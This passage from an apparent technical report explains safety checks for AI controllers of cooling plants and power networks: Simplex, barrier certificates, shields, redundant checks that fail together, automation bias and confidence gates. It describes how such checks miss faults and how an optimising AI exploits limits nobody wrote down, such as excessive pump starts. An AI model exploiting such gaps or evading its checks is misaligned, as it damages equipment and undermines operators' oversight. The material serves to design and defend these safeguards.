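A forward simulation predicts the consequences of the action before the valve moves. With a one-step forecast, the check accepts the action from 4.8 m or below, because one step can add 0.2 m and the limit is 5.0 m. But the valve is still open after that step, and closing it can take the level to 5.4 m. The simulation therefore also has to include the fallback of closing the valve. The AI's step and the two closing steps can add 0.6 m in total, so the action is safe only from 4.4 m or below.

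Three steps are enough here because a tank with a closed valve can stay as it is indefinitely. The strongest check requires a proof that, after the action, the fallback can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between states that are within the limits now and states from which the system can stay within them. For example, a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes can't stop it in time.

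An AI that sends setpoints, as Google's does, acts one level above the AI in the tank example. At that level, control engineers use a related device called a reference governor, which adjusts the setpoint before the control loop receives it. Comparing the setpoint with the limit isn't enough, because the loop can overshoot. If the tank's loop overshoots by up to 0.3 m, a setpoint of 4.8 m passes the comparison, but the tank can still overflow.

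### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design built on a recoverable fallback is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed so that plants could install new software safely. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that had demonstrated a better process on a pilot plant, but the factory never adopted it because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production.

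The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the output that most of them agreed on. But copies share the same bugs, and voting makes upgrades awkward. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the rest outvote the upgraded ones, and if they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

Simplex uses two controllers. One performs well but is unverified, and the other is simple and verified. At each step, a decision module works out where the first controller's command would take the plant. If the simple controller could still keep the plant safe from there, the module sends the command to the plant. If not, the simple controller takes over.

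A backup controller's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can keep the system safe. For the tank with its valve open, the region reaches up to 4.6 metres. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues) gives the example of a rover whose simple controller brakes as hard as it can. From speed v with deceleration a, the rover travels v²/(2a) before it stops. At 20 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, it travels 40 metres, so the switch to braking must happen while every obstacle is more than 40 metres away.

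*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a short verified program checks that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program runs late, a slow verified program sorts the list instead. Commands to a plant are harder to check because software often can't tell whether they are correct, but Simplex only needs to establish that the plant can recover from them.

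The Boeing 777 applies the same principle. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses Boeing 747 control laws with more than 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrates Simplex on an industrial chemical vapour deposition process, which coats surfaces with thin films.

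Google's cooling system has similar parts: an AI, a set of conventional rules, and checks between the AI and the plant. But Gamble and Gao do not give a recoverable region for the rules. Without one, the system might switch to the rules too late.

### Three ways to establish that recovery is possible

A barrier certificate is a function h of the plant's state with two properties. It is negative in every state that breaks a limit, and once it is zero or above, it can't become negative while the fallback is running. For the tank, one such function is

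h = 5.0 − level − 0.2 × (steps until the valve is closed)

At 4.6 m with the valve open, h is zero. The first closing step raises the level by at most 0.2 m but leaves one fewer step to take, so h doesn't fall. The same holds for the second step, after which the level stays constant. Any state in which h is at least zero is therefore permanently safe, and the check needs one line of arithmetic instead of a simulation.

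Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates to find the recoverable region for Simplex. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) applies them to a neural network that controls voltage in a microgrid, a small local power network. The hard part is finding the barrier function h. Software can search for it if the plant's equations are polynomials, but the search takes a moderate to large amount of computation, and the region it finds may be much smaller than the true safe region. Simulating the fallback at every step avoids the search, and engineers can update the simulation when the plant changes, but its errors grow with the length of the forecast.

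A shield restricts a learning system to actions that a formal model classifies as safe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes how to compute a shield for a plant with a finite number of states. The method treats the environment as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move. The algorithm first marks every state that violates a limit. It then marks every state from which the opponent can force the plant into a marked state, whatever the controller does, and repeats this step until there are no more states to mark.

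In the tank, the first round marks all levels above 4.8 m unless the valve is already closed. The second adds levels above 4.6 m with the valve fully open. A third round adds nothing, because the controller can still close the valve in time from 4.6 m or below. The shield then permits every action that avoids the marked states.

Computing time grows in proportion to the size of the model, which grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Nine measurements with ten levels each give a billion possible states, and twelve give a trillion. Current shields can handle models with billions of states, according to Koenighofer and colleagues. A cooling plant has thousands of sensors, so its engineers would have to correctly identify everything that has no bearing on safety and leave it out of the model.

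A shield can act before the AI chooses, by supplying a list of safe actions, or after, by replacing an unsafe choice. Google's system does something similar to both. Safety constraints limit the AI's search, and two verification layers then check the result. Constraining the search helps the AI find a good permitted action, so it needs the fallback less often.

A controller that plans several steps ahead and replans at every step has recursive feasibility if having a permitted plan now guarantees that it will have one at the next step. The one-step forecast check for the tank lacks this property. It permits the AI to add water at 4.8 m, but at 5.0 m with the valve open, no permitted action remains.

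Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, could not prove this property directly for their planner, so they had it keep the last good plan. Every plan must end in a region where a backup controller is known to be safe. The system carries out the first action and then looks for a new plan. If it finds none, it follows the rest of the old plan and then switches to the backup controller. For the tank, the stored plan would be to add water for one step and then close the valve. The program that proposes the plans can be unreliable, as long as a check confirms each plan before the system stores it.

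### What the guarantees assume

| Method | Plant model | Sensors | Disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier certificate | correct equations for the plant under the fallback | state known | within a bound that the proof includes |
| Absolute shield | includes every possible transition between states | state known | any that the model includes |
| Probabilistic shield | correct transitions and probabilities | state known | no more frequent than the model predicts |
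| Stored safe plan | error stays within stated confidence intervals | true state known, or within a known range | none beyond the model's error |

The tank example shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose rain can add 0.05 m per step and the level sensor may read 0.1 m too low. Rain can then add 0.15 m over three steps, which together with the sensor error lowers the highest safe reading from 4.4 m to 4.15 m. This limit is safe only if an outlet removes the rain after the valve has closed. Otherwise the level keeps rising, and no starting level is safe indefinitely.

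The plant can also change after engineers have finished the proof. If a worn valve takes three steps to close instead of two, an action from 4.4 m can end at 5.2 m even though the check worked as designed. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change a system's behaviour so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. Existing methods for designing backup controllers also set no deadline for correcting a dangerous course, according to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026).

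Faulty sensors can make the filter dangerous. If its navigation unit failed, the F-16 system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It therefore monitors its inputs and does not act when a system it relies on has failed. Typical tests check for missing signals and values outside a reasonable range. They catch a level sensor that has stopped working but not one that reads 0.1 m too low, and a second check that uses the same sensor won't catch that error either.

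When no action is completely safe, a probabilistic shield permits actions whose risk is low enough. Koenighofer and colleagues show that even a correct shield can allow more risk than its limit suggests. Suppose the limit is a 10 percent chance of harm over four steps. At each step, the shield checks only whether the risk from then on can stay within the limit, without counting the risks already taken. It can therefore permit the same risky action four times. If each use has a 10 percent chance of causing harm, the chance of harm over the four steps is about 34 percent.

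Koller and colleagues' guarantee covers the whole period of operation, so risk doesn't build up in this way. But it assumes that the model's confidence intervals contain the true error wherever the planner uses them. This type of verification layer is therefore exposed to the same mistakes as a confidence gate.

### Reject, replace or hand over

When an action fails a check, the equipment still needs a command. The simplest response is to reject the action and keep the previous command, as Google's plants may do. This is safe only if the previous command is safe to continue. In the tank, it can cause an overflow. Suppose the AI adds water at 4.4 m, which brings the level to 4.6 m with the valve open. The check correctly rejects another step of inflow. If the valve then stays open, the level reaches 4.8 m, and closing the valve after that can take it to 5.2 m.

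A second option is to replace the action with the nearest safe one. At 4.3 m, the AI could add the full 0.2 m. At 4.5 m, the filter would cut this to 0.1 m, which leaves 0.4 m for closing the valve. To avoid a sudden cut near the limit, the filter can also require that

next h ≥ (1 − γ) × present h

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, each step may use at most half of the remaining margin. With the valve open, the AI may add 0.2 m at 4.2 m, 0.1 m at 4.4 m and 0.05 m at 4.5 m. The inflow tapers off smoothly, but the filter starts to intervene earlier than it strictly has to.

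The nearest safe action can be a poor one. In an example from Koller and colleagues, a system at position 0 on a line can move one step left, stay, or move one step right. The left position has the highest reward but is unsafe, while the right position is safe and has a smaller reward. The AI recommends moving left at every step, and the nearest safe action is to stay, so the system never moves and never earns the reward on the right.

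Replacement also partly invalidates the confidence gate's check. If the AI proposes ten setpoints and the filter changes one of them, the model may never have evaluated the resulting combination. The new combination would have to pass the gate before the plant carries it out.

The third option is to hand control to the fallback, as Simplex does. This makes the strongest use of a verified controller, but the change can be abrupt and cause wear. Control can also switch rapidly between the AI and the fallback. Suppose the fallback takes over at 4.41 m and closes the valve. Water drains through the outlet, the level falls to 4.39 m, and the AI regains control and reopens the valve.

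To prevent this, designers can set a lower level for the return, such as 4.0 m, or require a person to restore AI control. In traditional Simplex, the simple controller keeps control permanently after it takes over. Phan and colleagues return control to the AI only if a simulation shows that it would not soon trigger another handover, or if the plant is far enough from the switching boundary. Both rules reduce switching, but the plant runs longer without the AI's savings.

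All three responses reduce performance more as the safe region shrinks. Koenighofer and colleagues compared shields for a simulated delivery drone flying between buildings in the wind. The shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour, which lowered its final reward. With a permitted risk of 3 or 5 percent, the drone learned faster and received a higher reward than with the strictest shield or no shield. A better fallback can also enlarge the safe region without adding risk. If the tank's valve could close in one step, the AI could add water at levels up to 4.6 m instead of 4.4 m.

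Unnecessary interventions can also lead people to turn the protection off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn off the F-16 system. Its designers had test pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used these flights to derive the rule that the system should wait until the last 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible.

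Sometimes no response satisfies every limit. An aircraft may have to enter a forbidden zone to avoid hitting the ground, and limits also conflict in real plants. Designers have to rank the limits in advance, or the software will resolve these conflicts in a way nobody chose.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

A check finds only violations of the limits that someone has specified. Suppose the tank's pump runs on electricity whose price changes every five minutes, and the AI can save a little money by switching the pump on or off at each change. That makes 144 starts a day. The water stays below 4.4 m and h never becomes negative, but the motor burns out. The proof was correct, but it didn't cover this failure because nobody had included a limit on pump starts.

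Such omissions are more dangerous with an optimizer. A rule-based controller that starts the pump twice a day would never exceed the missing limit, so the omission would go unnoticed, but an AI that minimises cost will exceed it whenever doing so is cheaper. Even when a limit is on the list, the cheapest permitted action is often right at that limit, so any error in its value matters more than it did under the old controller.

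Training an AI behind a filter can make it more dependent on the filter. Phan and colleagues trained neural networks to balance a simulated pendulum. In one version, the filter replaced every unsafe action, and the network learned only from the replacements. When they tested these networks from 1,000 starting positions, every run ended in an unsafe action, after an average of about 15 of 500 steps. Networks penalised for each unsafe action during training produced none. The penalty thus trained the network to stay within the limits itself, but a filter can penalise only violations it can detect, so this penalty would not have discouraged the 144 pump starts.

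The main reply to this objection is that people can examine a small checker far more thoroughly than they can examine an AI. Crenshaw (2008) traces the idea to Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. If the tank's level sensor reads to the nearest millimetre and the valve has three positions, there are 15,003 possible inputs for levels up to 5.0 m, and engineers can test them all. They don't have to repeat the tests when the AI changes, which is a major advantage if its developers retrain it often. Besides the arithmetic, they have to verify Sha's requirements that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults the designers have considered.

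This reply holds well for limits on commands, which need only a few lines of code, but less well for the stronger checks, because they contain a model of the plant. Google's 2016 system predicted temperature and pressure with ensembles of neural networks. A verification layer that relied on such predictions would be about as hard to examine as the AI it checks. Designers can keep the layer small by using crude worst-case bounds, such as 0.2 m per step for the tank, but then the AI loses some of the range in which it could have saved energy.

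Testing also can't show that the list of limits is complete. Hobbs and colleagues quote a description of specification as "difficult, unglamorous, and arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems. A short list at least lets people who know the equipment look for gaps. The F-16 team ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions, and its requirements forbid an automatic pull-up during landing or aerial refuelling. A pump manufacturer reading the tank's list could notice that it has no limit on pump starts. That omission would be much harder to find in the weights of a neural network.

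The confidence gate might not catch the omission. It measures confidence in the quantities the model predicts, such as energy use and water level, which may not include motor wear. Each pump start is also a familiar action whose effect on water level the model predicts well. A more reliable protection is to limit the AI to operating patterns the plant has already been through, for instance by allowing no more pump starts a day than the old controller did. This also guards against harms nobody has thought of, but it rules out savings that depend on running the plant in a new way.

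## Experiments and failure reports: do two checks fail together?

Suppose the cloud check and the site check each miss 1 percent of harmful actions. If their misses are unrelated, both checks will miss about 1 in 10,000 harmful actions. The second layer's value depends mostly on whether the misses are in fact unrelated.

### The arithmetic of a second check

If a tenth of each check's misses come from one shared cause, such as a thermometer that both read, that cause alone lets 0.1 percent of harmful actions through. The remaining misses, 0.9 percent for each check, coincide by chance in about 0.008 percent of cases (0.9 percent of 0.9 percent). The total is 0.108 percent, or about 1 in 925. The table gives the result for other common-cause fractions, the share of misses that have a common cause.

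| Common-cause fraction | Harmful actions that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 percent | 1 in 5,050 |
| 10 percent | 1 in 925 |
| 50 percent | 1 in 199 |
| 100 percent | 1 in 100 |

Improving each check separately hardly helps when a shared cause accounts for most joint failures. If engineers removed every unshared fault from both checks, the rate of joint failure would fall only from 1 in 925 to 1 in 1,000. Adding a third check with the same shared cause would have nearly the same effect.

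Two checks can also fail together even if they share no components, because some harmful actions are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 90 percent of harmful actions are so obvious that neither check misses them, and each check independently misses 10 percent of the rest. Each check then misses 1 percent of all harmful actions, and 1 in 1,000 gets past both, which is ten times the rate expected if their misses were independent across all harmful actions.

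False rejections add up, because either check can block an action by itself. If the cloud check wrongly blocks 5 percent of sound actions and the site check 2 percent, then 0.95 × 0.98, or 93.1 percent, of sound actions pass both checks and 6.9 percent are blocked. At 288 actions a day, the site check adds five or six fallbacks.

Whether the site check is worth adding depends on the costs. The earlier invented figures were a saving of 10 for a sound action and a loss of 100,000 for a harmful one. If 1 proposal in 1,000 is harmful, the cloud check alone would let through about one harmful action a year, for an expected loss of about 105,000. A site check with a common-cause fraction of a tenth would prevent about 94,000 of this loss, while its extra false rejections would cost about 20,000. It would save more than it costs unless it shared about four-fifths or more of its misses with the cloud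 check.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic experiment on whether separately written software fails separately. In multi-version or N-version programming, different people independently write versions of a program, and the versions vote on an output. Engineers had predicted very high reliability for such systems by assuming that the versions fail independently.

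Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program. Each version had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

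Six versions never failed, and the worst was right in 99 percent of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases. If failures were independent, the versions' individual failure rates would imply about 127 such cases. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

A two-layer filter lets a harmful action through when both of its checks fail, so the figure for pairs is more relevant here. Calculated from the published counts, one version failed on average in about 702 of the million cases, and a pair failed together in about 13. If the versions had failed independently, a pair would have failed together in about 0.4 cases. Adding a second version therefore reduced failures by a factor of 54, compared with about 1,900 under independence. The average common-cause fraction was about 2 percent.

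Individual pairs differed widely from this average. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed in every one of those cases. Version 20 was right in 99.9 percent of all cases, but as a backup for version 8 it would have caught none of its failures. Version 3 failed 2,297 times and version 24 failed 260 times, but they never failed on the same case. An operator who knows only how reliable each check is can't tell whether the plant's two checks tend to fail together.

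About half of the faults in the programs appeared in more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. When testing whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer missed one of the possible arrangements. Experience did not prevent shared faults, since the version by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with other versions.

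Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) explain in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that versions of a program can fail on the same inputs because of different mistakes, some of them in unrelated parts of the code. Reviewers who compare the code of a cloud check and a site check for identical bugs could therefore miss inputs that make both checks fail.

### The dispute over the experiment

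Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students criticized the result for years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the students' programming process casual and said 200 acceptance tests were too few. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed in 0.07 percent of cases on average, compared with 27 percent in an earlier UCLA experiment, although they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually hard.

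The critics also cited a later UCLA study of six versions of a program, each in a different language. Its teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these faults was identical. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the study had counted identical faults rather than joint failures. They also argued that its 64-page specification fixed so much of the design that the six programs were practically the same.

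Another objection was that versions that fail together may still give different wrong answers, and a voter would detect the disagreement. That is reasonable for programs with many possible outputs. But each check in a two-layer filter can only accept or reject, so when both wrongly accept an action, there is no disagreement to detect.

On whether versions fail independently, the evidence favours Knight and Leveson. A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA also rejected independence in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs and 921,000 cases. Redundancy still helped in both experiments. A vote among three versions lowered the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004 in the original experiment and from 0.006 to 0.0002 in NASA's. The critics may also be right that a stricter process would produce fewer shared faults.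 Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had shown this in a controlled experiment, and they limited their own conclusion to the one problem their students had programmed.

Testing can't easily establish that a particular pair of checks is independent. As with the ensemble members, confirming that fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful actions get past both checks would take about 30,000 harmful test actions, with none getting past both. A simulator can generate that many, but engineers choose which ones, and they may leave out the same cases they forgot when they wrote the limits. For life-critical software, which has to fail far more rarely, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at all.

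Extra versions of a program used to be expensive, so mainly safety-critical systems used the technique. Language models have made them cheap, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions of one specification. An operator could now generate a cloud check and a site check cheaply. But if one language model writes both, they will probably share more faults than programs written independently by two students.

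### Ariane 5: two units with the same software

On June 4, 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. Two units measured its orientation and movement, one active and the other running on standby in case the first failed. They had identical hardware and software, and both stopped for the same reason, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

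Each unit converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format that can't hold values above 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly early in its flight. On Ariane 5 the number became too large, and the standby unit shut down. The active unit did the same within 72 milliseconds, then sent a diagnostic pattern that the main computer used as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their extreme position, and the rocket veered off course and broke apart.

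If the active unit had suffered a random hardware fault, the backup would probably have been healthy and could have taken over. But when a software fault depends only on the input, two identical copies that receive the same input both fail, so the common-cause fraction is 100 percent.

Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error and protected four. They believed the other three either had physical limits or had a large margin of safety, so they left them unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent. The Board found no evidence that anyone had tested this belief against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification. The same thing can happen when a company copies a list of limits from one cooling plant to another, because the list may depend on facts about the old plant that nobody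 wrote down.

The response to the error turned a minor fault into the loss of the rocket. The conversion belonged to a function that served no purpose after lift-off, and the hardware in both units was working when their software switched them off. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes a rule that no sensor should stop sending its best available data. A plant needs a similar rule for its checks. If both checks stop on an unexpected value, something that doesn't run the same software has to keep the water cold.

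### CrowdStrike: a validator with the wrong number

The CrowdStrike failure is closer to a verification layer failing, because a program meant to check updates approved the faulty one. CrowdStrike is a US security company whose software watches Windows computers for signs of attack. The company often sends the software new detection rules, and a program called the Content Validator checks them before release. On July 19, 2024, a set of rules that had passed the validator crashed the computers that loaded it. The company's summary, *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), describes a widespread outage.

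CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the crash. A definition file stated that rules of this type would receive 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. The validator used the number in the definition file, so it accepted a rule that inspected the 21st input. When the software tried to read that input, it read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

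The mismatch did not show up in several earlier tests or in the first few releases of such rules to customers. One reason was that the 21st field had always contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never needed to read the missing input. These successes were therefore weak evidence of safety. Months without incident may likewise be weak evidence that a site check works if the AI has never proposed a wrong action near the limit.

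The validator compared the rules with a description of the software, and the description was wrong. The engineers wrote the rules in an interface based on the same definition file, so the rules and the validator relied on the same error. The checks at a cooling plant could fail in the same way. Suppose the cloud's description of the plant lists four pumps, but one is out for repair. The AI plans for four, and the cloud check approves the plan. A site check that uses a copy of the description will approve it too, but one that reads the pumps' actual status can reject it.

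CrowdStrike's fixes included a check of this better kind. The software on each computer now compares the number of inputs a rule needs with the number present. The company also began testing every new set of rules and releasing it in stages, starting with a small group of computers. Staged release would also help an operator with many data centres, since a wrong limit sent to every site at once would disable the same protection everywhere.

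Both failures happened in ordinary software and became famous because the damage was so large. They show that identical backups and validators can fail in this way, but an operator can't use two selected disasters to estimate how often this will happen.

### A cloud check and a site check on one thermometer

Suppose both checks rely on the supply-water thermometer from the earlier example, which reads 0.8°C too low. When the water is at 7.5°C, half a degree above its limit, both checks receive a reading of 6.7°C and approve an action that warms the water further. This happens even if different people wrote the checks and they run on different computers.

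If each check misses 1 percent of harmful actions, and a thermometer that both use causes 60 percent of those misses, 1 in 166 harmful actions will pass both. Giving the site check its own thermometer would reduce this to 1 in 10,000 if the two thermometers failed independently. But the same technician may calibrate both against the same faulty reference. If 10 percent of the thermometer-related misses remain common to both checks, the rate is about 1 in 1,450.

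A different kind of measurement avoids some of these shared errors. For example, the site can estimate the water temperature from the heat the water absorbs. Say the computers draw 1,000 kW, nearly all of which becomes heat in the water, and 48 kg of water flows past them each second. The water then warms by about 5°C. If it returns at 12.5°C, it must have left the chiller at about 7.5°C, so the supply thermometer's reading of 6.7°C is suspect. The estimate is cruder than a good thermometer's reading because it depends on a flow meter and the thermometer in the return pipe. However, an error in the supply thermometer doesn't affect it.

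When two measurements disagree, a site can stop following the AI even if nobody knows which measurement is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that took a similar precaution when a pair of programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, the flap control disconnected if the two programs' outputs differed by more than a threshold. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red. A cooling plant can't just stop, because the computers it cools would overheat. It needs a fallback controller that keeps cooling without the suspect thermometer, for instance by running the chillers at a fixed setting that engineers know is cold enough.

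Even with a shared thermometer, a site check can catch other faults, depending on what else is separate.

| Fault | What must be separate | Can the site check catch it with the same thermometer? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer reads low | sensor | no |
| AI's model predicts too low a temperature | model | yes, with its own prediction or a suitable limit on the setpoint |
| Limit is missing or too loose | author of the limits | yes, if another author got it right |
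| Command changes after the cloud check | computer and network | yes |

Models trained on data from the same faulty sensor can all learn its error, so an engineer's heat calculation is a more useful second check than another neural network trained on the same records.

The shared mistakes of the 27 programmers show that having separate authors write the limits is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Knight and Leveson concluded that leaving diversity to chance may not be enough, and noted that hardware designers look for common failures and change the design to remove them. A plant could do the same by giving the two authors different questions. The cloud team could list the ways an optimiser might exploit the plant's rules, and the chiller's manufacturer could list the conditions that damage the machine. The two lists would probably overlap less than two answers to the same question.

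Separate computers and networks protect the site check from faults in the cloud and from commands that change in transit. They also let the site reject an old command that arrives late. But if one server updates the software on both sides, a single faulty update can disable both checks. Updating the two on different days, with different people approving each update, takes little extra effort and keeps at least one tested check in service.

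### The operator as a second check

Before Google automated its cooling, operators approved each setting the AI recommended. They had different knowledge from the AI and shared no code with it. But an operator who sees a recommendation before making a judgement may accept errors they would otherwise have noticed, which psychologists call automation bias.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid with people who had none. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half with the aid and half with instruments alone. The researchers told both groups that the instruments were 100 percent reliable, so those with the aid could reliably check it against them. The group without the aid still performed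 better.

Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this only in a later analysis of the data, so being careful in general could explain both the feeling and the checking. Pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that had never appeared, so an operator's memory after an incident that the display confirmed an action is weak evidence that it did.

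A recent experiment measured how much wrong AI recommendations reduce the accuracy of clinicians' decisions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and asked which of three treatments each patient needed. The clinicians did three cases alone and then six with an AI's predictions. On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians made 62 percent of treatment decisions correctly without the AI and 50 percent correctly when they saw its wrong predictions. This is a net loss of about one in five of the decisions they would have got right alone.

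An operator's value as a second check depends on how many harmful actions he or she catches among those the software has approved. Suppose an operator would notice 90 percent of harmful actions unaided but only 70 percent of those that arrive with the software's approval. If the software misses 1 percent of harmful actions, the two checks together miss about 1 in 333. Using the unaided figure would give 1 in 1,000, which understates the miss rate by a factor of three.

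Operators also see harmful recommendations far less often than the clinicians did. In the experiment, researchers had classed the prediction as potentially harmful in half of the AI-assisted cases. In the cost example above, the cloud check would pass about one harmful action among roughly 100,000 a year. An operator who approved everything without looking would be right 99.999 percent of the time and would see nothing in daily work to suggest that this habit was wrong.

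### What people do when the AI abstains

A confidence gate changes the operator's task because it can hand over only the decisions that the model can't make with confidence. Calculations of how well this works are usually based on the assumption that people make these decisions as they would without any AI. In two experiments people decided differently, but the results conflict on whether their decisions were better.

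In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. They used 80 images on which an AI had deferred to human judgement. With each image, participants saw either no information about the AI, a note that it had deferred, its prediction, or both the note and the prediction. The note significantly improved accuracy, but only when the prediction was hidden.

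The choice of images favoured hiding the AI's prediction, because the researchers had balanced them so that the AI was wrong on half, making its prediction no better than a coin toss. A gate in a plant may reject many actions whose predicted effects are roughly right, and hiding those predictions would withhold useful information from the operator.

Jabbour and colleagues gave a second group of clinicians the same AI but replaced its wrong predictions, and a few correct ones, with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. This recovered part of the lost accuracy. But the clinicians withheld necessary treatment more often than they had without any AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Although each had ticked a box confirming that the hidden prediction could be either positive or negative, some may still have taken its absence as a sign that nothing was wrong.

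The difference between the experiments may come from what else people could see. With the photographs, the AI either gave its one answer or withheld it. With the patients, it could withhold a prediction for pneumonia while showing one for heart failure, so people saw a blank next to a confident answer. A system that recommends nine setpoints and leaves the tenth blank is more like the medical case. An operator might leave the tenth setting unchanged even though rising heat requires more cooling. A gate that rejects the whole combination avoids this contrast, and a plain message would make it clearer that the operator must now choose every setting.

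None of the participants in these experiments was running a plant. The students had little training, the clinicians treated hypothetical patients, and the people who labelled photographs could not affect what happened next. The pilots are the closest match because they supervise automated equipment for a living. Cooling-plant operators can often reverse a bad action before it does damage, but power-network operators may not have time to. It is reasonable to expect automation bias in both kinds of control room, but the 12-point drop among clinicians doesn't predict its size in either.

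Supervisors can measure operators' catch rate on site by inserting a known bad recommendation into the approval screen about once a week, with equipment in place to block it if an operator accepts it. If operators reject 40 of 52 test recommendations in a year, their catch rate is 77 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 64 to 86 percent. Operators who know about the tests will probably look more carefully, which is useful, but the result will apply only while the tests continue.

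## Simulation experiments on power networks

A mistake on a power network can cut off thousands of customers, so researchers can rarely test a learned controller on a live one. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that tests in real environments are rare and mostly limited to low-risk settings, such as energy management in buildings. Most of the evidence about filters on power networks therefore comes from simulators.

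### A confidence gate on 907 buses

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, built a confidence gate for a distribution network, the lower-voltage part of the grid that delivers power to homes and businesses. The larger of two simulated networks had 907 buses, the points where lines, loads and generators connect. At each of 24 hourly steps, a neural network called the actor chose an action, a list of 286 numbers that set 102 generators, 13 batteries, 10 capacitor banks and a transformer.

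Other neural networks, called critics, each predicted a range of possible future returns for an action. These returns combine operating costs with penalties for overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits. Zhang ran each of six critics several times with dropout, so every action received many predictions. Each critic learned from its own estimate of the next step, which avoids the fault that Ghasemipour and colleagues found in ensembles with shared targets.

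Zhang splits the spread of these predictions into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose one critic predicts that the future cost is equally likely to be 10 or 12, and another predicts 14 or 16. The two lower costs, 10 and 14, average 12, and the two higher costs, 12 and 16, average 14. Each critic's costs are 2 away from these averages, and the epistemic uncertainty is the square of that distance, 4. The aleatoric uncertainty is the variance within each prediction, which is 1. If both critics had predicted 8 or 18, the epistemic uncertainty would be zero and the aleatoric uncertainty 25.

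Zhang shows that the aleatoric estimate rises as the simulated environment becomes noisier. But the gate uses only the epistemic estimate to decide whether to hand over control, so it would pass the action that costs 8 or 18.

To set the threshold, Zhang collected simulated states in which the learned controller had done much worse than a reference controller. These states came from stress scenarios such as load surges, price spikes and sudden losses of solar power. The threshold is set so that a chosen share of these states, called the miss tolerance, have uncertainty scores below it. With 200 bad states and a tolerance of 0.10, the 20 states with the lowest scores would stay with the learned controller and the other 180 would go to the fallback controller. The fallback is an optimizer that uses a simplified model of the network to find the cheapest action within the limits for the coming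 hour.

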